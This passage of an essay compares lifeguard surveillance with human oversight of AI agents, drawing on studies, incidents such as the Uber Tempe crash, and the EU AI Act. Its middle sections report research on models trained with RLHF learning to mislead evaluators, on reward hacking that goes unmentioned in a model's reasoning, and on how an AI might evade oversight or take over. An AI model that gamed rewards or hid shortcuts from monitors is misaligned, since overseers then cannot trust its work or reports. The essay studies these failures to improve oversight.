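Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several studies in which agents performed better with a person's help than alone. People know things about the task that the agent does not, such as which substitute they would accept if their first choice were unavailable. In the first Magentic-UI study, eight of nine completed attempts to order a particular pizza succeeded. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *AI Consilium* describes medical trials in which AI assistance improved doctors'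 performance but did not necessarily make them better than the AI alone.

### Inattention and missing evidence

An overseer can miss a failure because they did not look properly, or because even a careful look at what was in front of them would not have revealed it. Lifeguards face both problems, since a guard's mind can wander and ripples can hide a body from a guard who is fully alert. The failures in these studies range between the two extremes:

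| Failure | What the overseer saw | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous command | The command, in a short request | Reading the request |
| Estimated aquarium price | A plausible total and a long log | Noticing that the agent had guessed a price |
| Ignored refunds | Plausible code that passed its checks | Reading the logic closely, or testing a charge with an equal refund |
| One fly used for the whole group | A result within the permitted margin | Reviewing the calculation |
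| Labels shifted by one frame | A plausible graph | Comparing the frame numbers in the two sources |

Checking more outputs helps less when a failure is hard to see even on a careful check. Suppose an overseer carefully checks half of an agent's outputs, and a careful check reveals a certain kind of failure 90% of the time. The overseer catches 45% of these failures, and could catch 90% by carefully checking everything. If a careful check reveals the failure only 10% of the time, checking everything raises detection from 5% to 10%.

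The permission requests are the clearest case of inattention, because anyone who read and understood the dangerous command had all the evidence they needed. In the coding experiment, inattention was at most part of the problem. Participants failed to fix 17 of 35 silent faults even in the second round, when they had seen their earlier results and some suspected a trap. The 23 cases that ended with general checks are harder to classify, because a person who only reruns the supplied example may be saving effort or may not know what else to test.

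Real incidents are often just as ambiguous. Wang and colleagues studied 695 reported failures of AI systems, and in 152 of them nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In one case, the consulting firm Deloitte gave an Australian government department a A$440,000 report that contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a judge. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication. The references looked normal, but anyone could have discovered the problem by looking them up.

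In another case, an agent from the company Lovable wrote an access check backwards, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. Trying to open a protected page without permission would have revealed the flaw. The 152 cases were recorded because somebody eventually noticed them, so they cannot show how many silent failures nobody has found.

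## Where do lifeguards and AI overseers differ?

When a swimmer drowns in a public pool, somebody finds the body, usually within minutes or hours, and people ask why the lifeguard did not notice. But a wrong figure in an AI agent's report may never be noticed. Wu documented failures that went unnoticed for up to 60 days, and there may be others that Wu never found.

An overseer looks better than they are when some of the errors they miss are never discovered. If an overseer catches 30 of 50 errors, and only two of the 20 they missed are ever discovered, they will seem to have caught 30 of 32, or 94%, when they actually caught 60%.

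Hidden misses also make it harder for overseers to improve. Participants in the coding experiment got better at fixing silent faults after seeing how their earlier programs performed, but an overseer whose misses stay hidden doesn't get that feedback. Individual lifeguards also get little feedback, because serious rescues are rare, but a death at least gives the authorities a reason to investigate. After Choi Kan-choi's death in Hong Kong, the coroner called for a mechanism to review accidents.

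### Knowledge, skill and speed

Lifeguards know what emergency to look for. Drowning people behave in different ways, but the emergency is always a person who cannot keep breathing. An AI agent can fail in ways that nobody has listed and that look unlike earlier failures, so a lifeguard's main skill, recognising trouble on sight, is less useful to its overseer. Someone who has learned to check for invented references may not think to check whether one program numbers its data from 0 and another from 1.

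A lifeguard can also see that someone is drowning without being a better swimmer than they are, but judging an AI's answer often takes the same knowledge as producing it. The physicians who used CORA, for example, never corrected its errors on questions they had got wrong themselves. As AI systems improve, a larger share of their remaining errors will probably be on questions the overseer could not have answered either. Some errors, such as invented references, are still easy to check for without expertise.

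Agents can also work faster than people read, while swimmers move at a human pace. At 240 words a minute, a person would need about 30 minutes to read the 7,230-word Magentic-One log. A pool can hold only so many swimmers, but a company can start another hundred agents without hiring another overseer.

### Pausing, copying and undoing

Some differences favour the overseer. A lifeguard has to watch events as they happen, while an overseer can pause an agent, reread its log the next day or run a copy on test data. Pausing the agent before it does damage removes much of its advantage in speed.

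Many errors in software are also reversible. Even after an overseer misses one, a user can restore an earlier version of a file or withdraw a faulty report. But fixing the code does not undo every consequence. Correcting Lovable's backwards access check, for instance, could not restore the privacy of user records that people had already seen.

Because software is easy to copy, Lovable's flaw went live in many applications, whereas one swimmer's drowning does not cause drownings at other pools. But once somebody finds a flaw like that, the developer can correct it everywhere, while a lifeguard who learns from a miss does not improve other lifeguards.

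### Why rewarding approval can reward hidden errors

The signs of drowning come from the body's need for air, and they stay the same however many times lifeguards miss them. But developers train many AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' work, so an evaluator's mistakes can affect how a system later behaves.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers. Developers use these judgments to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate a new answer. They then repeatedly adjust the original model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings.

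RLHF rewards correct answers as long as people can recognise them. It also rewards wrong answers that look right, because evaluators give them the same rating. The table uses illustrative approval rates to show how this could affect 100 answers: 90% for correct answers, 10% for obvious errors and 80% for convincing errors.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 50 |
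| Obvious errors | 40 | 10 |
| Convincing errors | 10 | 40 |
| Answers approved | 57 | 78 |
| Share of errors approved | 24% | 66% |

The model is no more accurate after training, but its approval rate has risen by 21 percentage points. The evaluators are exactly as good as before at judging each kind of answer, but they miss more errors because fewer of the errors are ones they can recognise. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever people approve.

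In this example, overseers still approve correct answers more often than convincing errors, 90% to 80%. RLHF should therefore make the model more accurate if it can learn to answer correctly. The danger is greatest on tasks that are too hard for the model, where it can gain approval only by making its errors less obvious.

### An early experiment

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real evaluators. Earlier studies mostly used models that had been instructed or deliberately trained to mislead. Wen and colleagues instead used ordinary RLHF, without instructing the models to mislead.

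In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task and compared the models before and after RLHF. Evaluators were not told which version they were judging, and they earned more for correct decisions.

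For the passage questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on the preferences of people who compare chatbots online. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward agreed with evaluators' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (0.63).

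Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across the three versions of the experiment, while correctness barely improved. The table shows how the evaluators' performance changed. A miss here is a wrong answer that the evaluator accepted.

| Task and reward | Misses before | Misses after | All wrong verdicts before | All wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
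| Passage questions, chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than they would have by tossing a coin, which would have given 50% wrong verdicts.

Carelessness does not explain the change. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the passage questions both before and after RLHF. They spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But some of the wrong programs now passed every test the evaluators wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The programs were also harder to read. On the passage questions, arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and evaluators found the invented evidence in them more convincing.

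When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is the best evidence that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

The experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is today. The models were small, with about seven billion adjustable values each, and the tasks were hard for them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), or very roughly 3,750 words, which would take about 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Nobody could read one properly in three minutes. The programming result does not have this problem, but it rests on only ten evaluators and only just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

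Wen and colleagues also tested a method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In earlier work, the method had identified flawed programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained a model to write them. It did little better than guessing on models trained with ordinary RLHF. An overseer who is good at catching planted faults may therefore be much worse at catching faults that arise from ordinary training.

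### When an AI stops mentioning its shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of trouble. One sign is a mention of reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. This sign is useful only as long as models that take shortcuts also mention them in their reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when training put pressure on this reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results, which come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose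 from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who judged the model by its language would have thought that reward hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise. The number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% fall was in how often certain terms appeared, which is different from how many shortcuts the model mentioned.

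In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. But this was only one small run, and its figures depend on how well Google could recognise a shortcut from the finished solution.

Overseers may also start to rely on a sign before anyone has tested it. Cheng points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

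Models learn from examples as well as rewards. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* attributes much of the safety-related behaviour of Google's Gemini models to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. If people choose the examples, their blind spots can still affect the model. But imitation does not repeatedly select whatever wins approval, so RLHF experiments may not capture everything a model learns from people.

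### Dangers the AI never thinks about

Even a complete and honest record of an AI's reasoning might not reveal a danger. In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, johnswentworth (2022) argues that the AI may never have thought about the danger. The post compares humanity to the Hawaii chaff flower, which died out because people were building nearby. Nobody planned to destroy the plant, and the builders probably didn't think about it much.

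In the same way, a very powerful AI might pursue a large project, such as designing a fusion generator, that changes the environment so much that people die as a side effect. An overseer who could read all its thoughts would find no plan to kill anyone. To raise the alarm, the overseer would have to work out the consequences of a complicated plan without help from the AI's reasoning.

Several people objected in the comments. Buck replied that people will be watching for an AI that tries to gain power, so the most obvious way for it to succeed is to stop them from noticing, which would require thinking about what they might notice. Kaj Sotala similarly found it odd that a superintelligent AI could plan to take over the world without considering how people would respond.

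Rohin Shah made the objection more precise. As long as an AI runs on computers that people control, many of its simplest plans would fail because they would reveal its aims and lead people to turn it off. If it chooses plans that take more work instead, either it is reasoning about what people would notice, or its training has taught it to avoid the simpler ones. In the second case, overseers had a chance to spot the problem during training, though Shah conceded that they might not have been smart enough to do so.

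johnswentworth replied to Buck that their disagreement depended on how powerful the AI was. An AI far more capable than people would have little reason to plan around their resistance, just as a skilled political operator can ignore a small protest that the officials who matter will never see. In the later exchange with Shah, johnswentworth said the argument applied even to AIs only slightly more capable than humans. Shah's objection is strongest for those AIs, because people could still turn them off and they would have to plan for that.

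Buck also suggested asking the AI directly whether people would be happy with the results of its plan. johnswentworth answered that nobody knows how to train an AI to report what it knows, and that the question misses effects people would never notice but would object to if they did. To catch those effects, overseers would have to know what else to ask. William_S proposed rewarding an AI for criticisms that make people unhappy with a plan, but acknowledged that it might also turn them against good plans. Wen and colleagues' experiment had a similar problem, because there too the reward depended on what persuades a person.

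Another commenter, leogao, distinguished three cases: the AI intends the harm, foresees it but does not care, or does not realise it will happen. Getting an AI to disclose what it knows would help only with harms it foresees.

An AI doesn't need superhuman abilities to cause harm it does not foresee. If an agent shifts every label by one frame because it has overlooked a difference between Python and MATLAB, its reasoning trace will show no worry about the shift. An overseer who reads the trace only for signs of bad intent, or for doubts the agent has expressed, will find nothing wrong, so the overseer has to check the calculation. The objections to johnswentworth's post are strong against the idea that an AI could take over the world without thinking about people, but they don't help with this more ordinary failure.

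### Which findings about lifeguards carry over

The differences affect some conclusions from lifeguarding more than others:

| Finding about lifeguards | Does it apply to AI overseers? |
|---|---|
| A trained watcher can miss a failure in plain view | Yes. Studies of people overseeing AI show this directly. |
| A list of misses does not reveal the detection rate | Yes, and the problem is worse because some misses never surface. |
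| People miss a larger share of rare targets | Probably, but the experiments used images and moving scenes, so the effect may differ for someone reading a log. |
| Detection falls during an hour's watch | Partly. An overseer who can pause the agent can rest without leaving it unwatched. |
| Experienced watchers recognise trouble more often | For familiar kinds of failure. Experience may help less with new ones. |
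| Glare, ripples and distance hide a body | No, although a trace can also leave out or obscure the evidence. |

Lifeguards' failures are a better guide to AI oversight than their successes. Lifeguards probably save many lives, but they look for one kind of emergency, whose signs do not change in response to their mistakes. Their success is therefore weak evidence that a person watching an AI agent will catch most of its failures. The overseer's main advantages are being able to pause the agent and undo its actions, which reduces the harm from some missed failures but does not make a convincing error easier to see.

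Measured detection rates also go out of date faster for AI overseers than for lifeguards. Drowning swimmers show the same signs today as they did ten years ago. But an overseer who caught 80% of one model's errors might catch a much smaller share of its successor's, even if the successor makes fewer errors overall, because training may have removed mainly the errors that were easy to see.

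## Does appointing a watcher make others less careful, and who is blamed for a miss?

A lifeguard is rarely the only person who could notice a child in trouble. If parents watch less closely because a guard is on duty, the guard's detection rate overstates how much protection the guard adds.

Suppose a parent would notice 80% of emergencies alone and a guard would notice 70% (both figures are invented). If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, so together they catch 94%. If the parent relaxes and notices only 50%, together they catch 85%, which is still better than the 80% the parent would catch alone. The guard makes the child less safe only if the parent's rate falls below about 33%.

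### Parents at guarded pools

More than half of the 1,003 parents surveyed for Safe Kids Worldwide's *Keeping Kids Safe In and Around Water* (2016) thought that a lifeguard, when present, was primarily responsible for supervising their child at the pool.

That is an opinion about responsibility, and parents may not act on it. Their answers about swimming lessons show why it is hard to tell. Sixty percent said they would worry less about drowning if their child had taken lessons. Yet parents whose children had taken lessons were more likely than other parents to worry about drowning more than other dangers (61% against 43%), perhaps because worried parents book lessons.

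Royal Life Saving WA's *Parental Supervision At Aquatic Facilities* describes a 2019 study that observed 449 children and their carers at two public pools in Western Australia. Only 44% of female carers provided ideal supervision, compared with 72% of male carers. About 22% of carers used their phones, and none of them provided ideal supervision. The study did not include unguarded pools, so it cannot show whether the presence of lifeguards made carers less attentive.

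In *Unobtrusive Observation of Caregiver-Child Pairs at Public Pools and Playgrounds*, Petrass and Blitvich (2013) compared 705 pairs of carers and children at six indoor pools in Victoria, Australia, with 327 pairs at four playgrounds. They scored each carer's attention, distance from the child and continuity of watching.

| Supervision | Preschool, pools | Preschool, playgrounds | School age, pools | School age, playgrounds |
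|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 14.6% | 13.7% | 46.0% | 31.7% |
| Poor | 20.9% | 22.7% | 24.6% | 33.3% |
| Sound | 21.4% | 20.9% | 16.7% | 20.3% |
| Good or excellent | 43.1% | 42.7% | 12.6% | 14.6% |

Carers watched preschool children about equally well at playgrounds and pools. School-age children were more often unsupervised at pools, but much of that difference came from carers who scored "absent" at a pool and would have scored "poor" at a playground.

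Petrass and Blitvich suggest that carers may think responsibility passes to the lifeguard, but say the real reason is unknown. Pools differ from playgrounds in other ways. All four playgrounds were unfenced, so parents there had to worry about a child wandering off. Many school-age children can also swim, which may reassure their parents whether or not a lifeguard is present.

Carers' reactions to risky behaviour are more suggestive. They were more likely to step in at playgrounds as the risk of injury rose, but less likely to step in at pools when children ran, play-fought or entered the water dangerously. They may have left the lifeguards to enforce the rules. But the children's ages could also explain the pool finding, because carers who watched closely stepped in more often, and the children they watched closely were mostly younger and may have been less rowdy.

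Carers seldom report being less careful when lifeguards are present. In an Australian beach study that Petrass and Blitvich cite, about a fifth of carers believed lifeguards could provide the best supervision, but only 3.6% said they supervised less in the patrolled area. People may not notice or admit that they do this.

None of this evidence shows that a lifeguard's presence causes parents to watch their children less. Researchers could test this better by observing families at the same beach shortly before and after the guards finish for the day.

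Guards can also make swimmers more careful. Part of their job is to enforce rules, and a child who expects a whistle may decide not to run or push. The size of this effect is unclear. Petrass and Blitvich cite a study of a public pool in Alabama that counted about 91 dangerous acts an hour, so any deterrence there was far from complete. But the count doesn't show how many there would have been with no one enforcing the rules.

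### When an institution relies on its overseer

Organisations can also lower their guard when they appoint someone to watch. Ben Green examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight those policies assign to them. He argued that requiring it anyway does harm, because it reassures the public and lets agencies adopt flawed systems they could not otherwise justify.

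Green would therefore put the burden on the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that case.

The argument depends on what the agency would do without the oversight requirement. If it would abandon the flawed system, the requirement does harm. If it would run the same system with nobody watching, even a poor overseer may help a little. In one well-documented case, the death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018, a company relied on its overseer while weakening other protections.

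### The Uber test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system hit and killed Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes these steps:

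| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | The system reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, still outside its path |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her |
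| 1.2 | It predicts a collision with a bicycle and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Its sensors had detected her in good time, but the system discarded its record of her earlier positions whenever it changed its classification of her, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them.

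Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard, or the driver time to take over, but the system did not alert the driver when the delay began. If the hardest braking the system allowed could no longer prevent a crash after the delay, the system was designed not to brake hard just to soften the impact.

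The Volvo also had its own emergency braking. Uber disabled it during self-driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise if both systems sent commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its standard braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

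These decisions had technical reasons, so the driver's presence was not their only cause. But they left Uber relying on the driver to handle emergencies that the system would not.

### What the safety driver was doing

Video from inside the car showed that Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. Her final glance began about six seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and lasted about five seconds, which was most of the time she had to intervene.

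Records from streaming services showed that a television programme was playing on Vasquez's account throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at the time. NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging app on a company phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

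The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin responding in time to prevent the crash. Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view. But its investigators also described people as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. An attentive driver is a fair standard for judging what Vasquez could have done, but Uber could not assume that its drivers would stay attentive for a whole shift.

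In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin presents the streaming as an example of the vigilance decrement. That explanation doesn't fit the timing well, because the programme started before the car reached a public road. The NTSB instead blamed automation complacency, which can build up over many trips. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode.

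### What the board said about Uber

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It said that Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and failure to address their complacency contributed to the crash, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

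Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record how the system behaved. About five months before the crash, after installing a tablet that made the recording easier, it gave both jobs to one person. The change let Uber run more cars, but it removed a second person who might have noticed a hazard or objected to the phone.

Uber had cameras pointed at its drivers but rarely reviewed the footage, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, it identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash.

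Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, added a statement calling the crash "predictable and avoidable". He attributed automation complacency to the company as well as the driver, because Uber had stopped using a second person when testing seemed to be going well.

Arizona also required less of Uber because a person was in the car. A 2018 executive order required companies testing cars with no one inside to declare, among other things, that the car could reach a reasonably safe state if its system failed. Companies with an operator in the car were exempt, so Uber never made this declaration. This resembles the reassurance that worries Green, although the exemption may have changed little in practice, because the state had no process for checking whether the declarations were true.

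### Who faced the consequences

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Uber later settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, according to Fortune (2019).

Polk, Yavapai County's chief prosecutor, took over the decision on criminal charges because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. In a letter of March 4, 2019, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but did not explain why. Polk returned the case for further review and recommended that an expert analyze what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

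Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a felony, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court could reclassify the offence as a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had made a crash a matter of time by putting her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor left out the recording work that Uber had added to her job, but that work did not distract Vasquez in the final seconds before the crash.

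### The moral crumple zone

Someone in Vasquez's position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

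One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the command to close had been sent. Blaming the operators for misreading the situation obscures how misleading the panel was.

In another example from Htin, social workers who use an algorithm to assess families can expect blame if they override it and a child is harmed, or if they follow it and its advice proves discriminatory.

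The Uber case fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez, the driver, was the only person convicted of a crime, even though Uber had designed the system, disabled the Volvo's braking and removed the second operator. But she had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. She could have seen Herzberg and braked, and she knew that Uber banned phone use. It is reasonable to hold her responsible for looking away, but much less so to treat her conviction as a full explanation of Herzberg's death.

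### Why someone still has to answer

Removing the human overseer would not solve the problem of blame. Nobody can discipline or prosecute software, and if no person is responsible for its decisions, an organisation may find it easy to blame the algorithm for a bad one. A person who expects to answer for a decision also has a reason to check it.

Someone harmed by an automated decision also needs a person who can reconsider it. Manheim and Homewood count appeals to human review as a form of oversight that remedies errors after they happen. Reviewing an appeal takes less attention than live monitoring. A person appealing against a refused benefit points to the suspected error, so the reviewer does not have to find it among thousands of correct decisions. Appeals do not help with errors that the affected person never discovers.

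EU data protection law already restricts decisions made solely by machines when they significantly affect someone. According to the World Economic Forum's 2026 opinion article *The oversight paradox*, regulators do not accept a token review as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to assess the relevant data.

The case for naming a responsible person is strong, but that person need not be the one watching the screen. At Uber, a manager could have been accountable for the decision to use one driver per car, and the driver for following the phone policy. Elish objects to holding people accountable for things they could not control, which dividing responsibility this way would largely avoid.

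### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include certain AI systems used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

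- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

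Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to stay aware of automation bias. This duty is narrower than the one the World Economic Forum article describes, which requires overseers themselves to stay alert to the bias. A warning in the manual and a training session might partly meet the provider's duty. But knowing about a bias does not remove it, and Uber's drivers had learned about their system's limitations during three weeks of training.

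Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, and to AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The dates now in force depend on the outcome of that proposal and can be found in the current text of the Act.

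### Being present and being able to detect failures

Htin complains that the AI Act requires an overseer to be present but not to be capable of overseeing. This is somewhat unfair, since Article 14 also mentions understanding and monitoring. But the article sets no detection rate and does not require anyone to measure how many failures an overseer catches.

The difference between the two duties is clear if we apply them to Uber:

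| | Duty to have a person present | Duty to show that the person can detect failures |
|---|---|---|
| Typical evidence | Job description, staff rota, training record | Share of failures noticed in realistic conditions |
| Would Uber have met it? | Yes, with a trained driver in every car | Probably not, since it rarely checked whether drivers were watching |
| Main weakness | The person may miss nearly everything | Testing is expensive and covers only failures that someone has anticipated |

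Negligence law could enforce the second duty even where regulations stop at the first. Under a test named after the American judge Learned Hand, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

To apply this to an overseer, a court would need to know how much harm the overseer prevents, not just that one was present. Suppose an unsupervised AI system would cause an average of $1 million of harm a year, and an overseer costs $100,000. An overseer who stops 60% of the harm saves $600,000 and is worth appointing. One who stops 5% saves only $50,000, so the company should spend the money on a better precaution.

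Htin points out that the burden can also be impossible to meet. If a hospital uses AI to find tumours from patterns no doctor can see, a doctor cannot check the result by looking at the same image. A court might then decide that nobody was negligent, or conclude in hindsight that someone must have been.

Htin proposes dividing the duty between AI developers and users. Organisations that use AI would have to design the overseer's job around human abilities and train people on how the system fails. A judge, for example, might have to record reasons for a sentence before seeing the algorithm's risk score. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer could show it had followed a recognised safety standard. Developers and users would both have to monitor systems after release and report failures.

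This would move some of the blame away from the nearest operator, but a developer can follow a risk-management standard and keep thorough records without knowing whether its overseers notice failures. If the records alone protect it from liability, the law could again reward nominal oversight. Courts could prevent this by requiring any company that relies on a human overseer in its defence to provide evidence that the overseer detects failures, such as results from tests with planted faults.

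The World Economic Forum article proposes that the law require a "demonstrated ability to override the system". This is better than requiring only that someone be present, but Vasquez would probably have met it. She could disengage Uber's system at any time by braking or turning the wheel, and she had taken manual control earlier in the same trip, after the system alerted her that it was disengaging.

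## What helps a watcher catch more failures?

Rafaela Vasquez could have braked at any time, but she was looking away when she needed to brake. Pool operators have tried practice drills, surprise tests, shorter watches and underwater cameras to help lifeguards notice more, and each has a counterpart in AI oversight. Few studies have measured whether any of these raises the share of failures that people catch.

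### Practice on examples

Lifeguards rarely see a drowning at work, so they get few chances to learn what one looks like. In *Beyond certification*, Sharpe, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether simulated drownings could make up for this. They randomly divided 48 novice lifeguards, with an average of two and a half years' experience, into three equal groups. One group practised spotting drownings for half an hour a week over four weeks, another did a weekly memory exercise, and the third had no training.

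In the practice sessions, a trainer showed clips of an animated pool, varying the number of bathers and the length of the drownings. The guards wrote down how many drownings they saw, where and when. If they missed one, the trainer replayed the clip and pointed it out. The trainer showed them 96 drownings in total but never told them what to look for or how to scan.

All three groups took the same test before and after the four weeks. They watched a half-hour film of 16 people in a real pool, in which a swimmer floated face down for 30 seconds on six occasions. The groups did about equally well the first time. After the training, the results were:

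| Group | Drownings caught, out of 6 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Practised spotting drownings | 5.25 | 88% |
| Memory exercise | 3.19 | 53% |
| No training | 3.50 | 58% |

People who did the memory exercise got better at it but not at spotting drownings. In a separate experiment, lifeguards with about ten years' experience caught an average of 4.69 out of 6 drownings across this film and a matching animation, so two hours of practice seems to have brought novices at least to that level.

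The test may overstate how much the training helped, though. The drownings in the film happened in similar places and at similar times to those in the animation, so the practice may partly have taught guards where to look. The researchers also counted only hits and misses in this experiment, so the scores cannot show whether the trained guards noticed more drownings or were just more willing to report one.

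Practice did not stop attention from fading during the half-hour. Detection fell about as much in the trained group as in the other two. Two weeks later, nine of the 16 trained guards took the test again and averaged 5.00, down from 5.44. The drop was not statistically significant, but nine people are too few to show that the skill lasts.

Teaching guards how to move their eyes has worked less well. WIRH's *How can training improve lifeguard incident detection?* (2021) reports that studies of scanning strategies have found little or no improvement in detection. This fits the evidence that experienced guards differ from novices mainly in how they interpret what they see.

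Airport security screeners also learn from examples. They practise on X-ray images, using software that sets harder exercises as they improve. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, reports that screeners' performance improved with this training.

The closest evidence for people who oversee AI is the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Participants fixed more silent faults after they had seen how their earlier programs performed, although growing familiarity with the tasks may explain some of the gain. A training course could similarly give overseers dozens of agent runs with known faults and show them each fault they missed. It would probably help most with the kinds of faults it included.

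### Meetings and surprise drills

Managers can also try to make lifeguards more alert. *A Brief Intervention to Improve Lifeguard Surveillance at a Public Swimming Pool* (Schwebel, Lindsay and Simpson, 2007) describes a one-hour meeting for the 14 guards at an outdoor pool, halfway through the summer. The researchers told the guards how often they had been distracted and how often swimmers took risks. The pool's director described a recent death at a similar pool, and the group discussed ways to scan the water.

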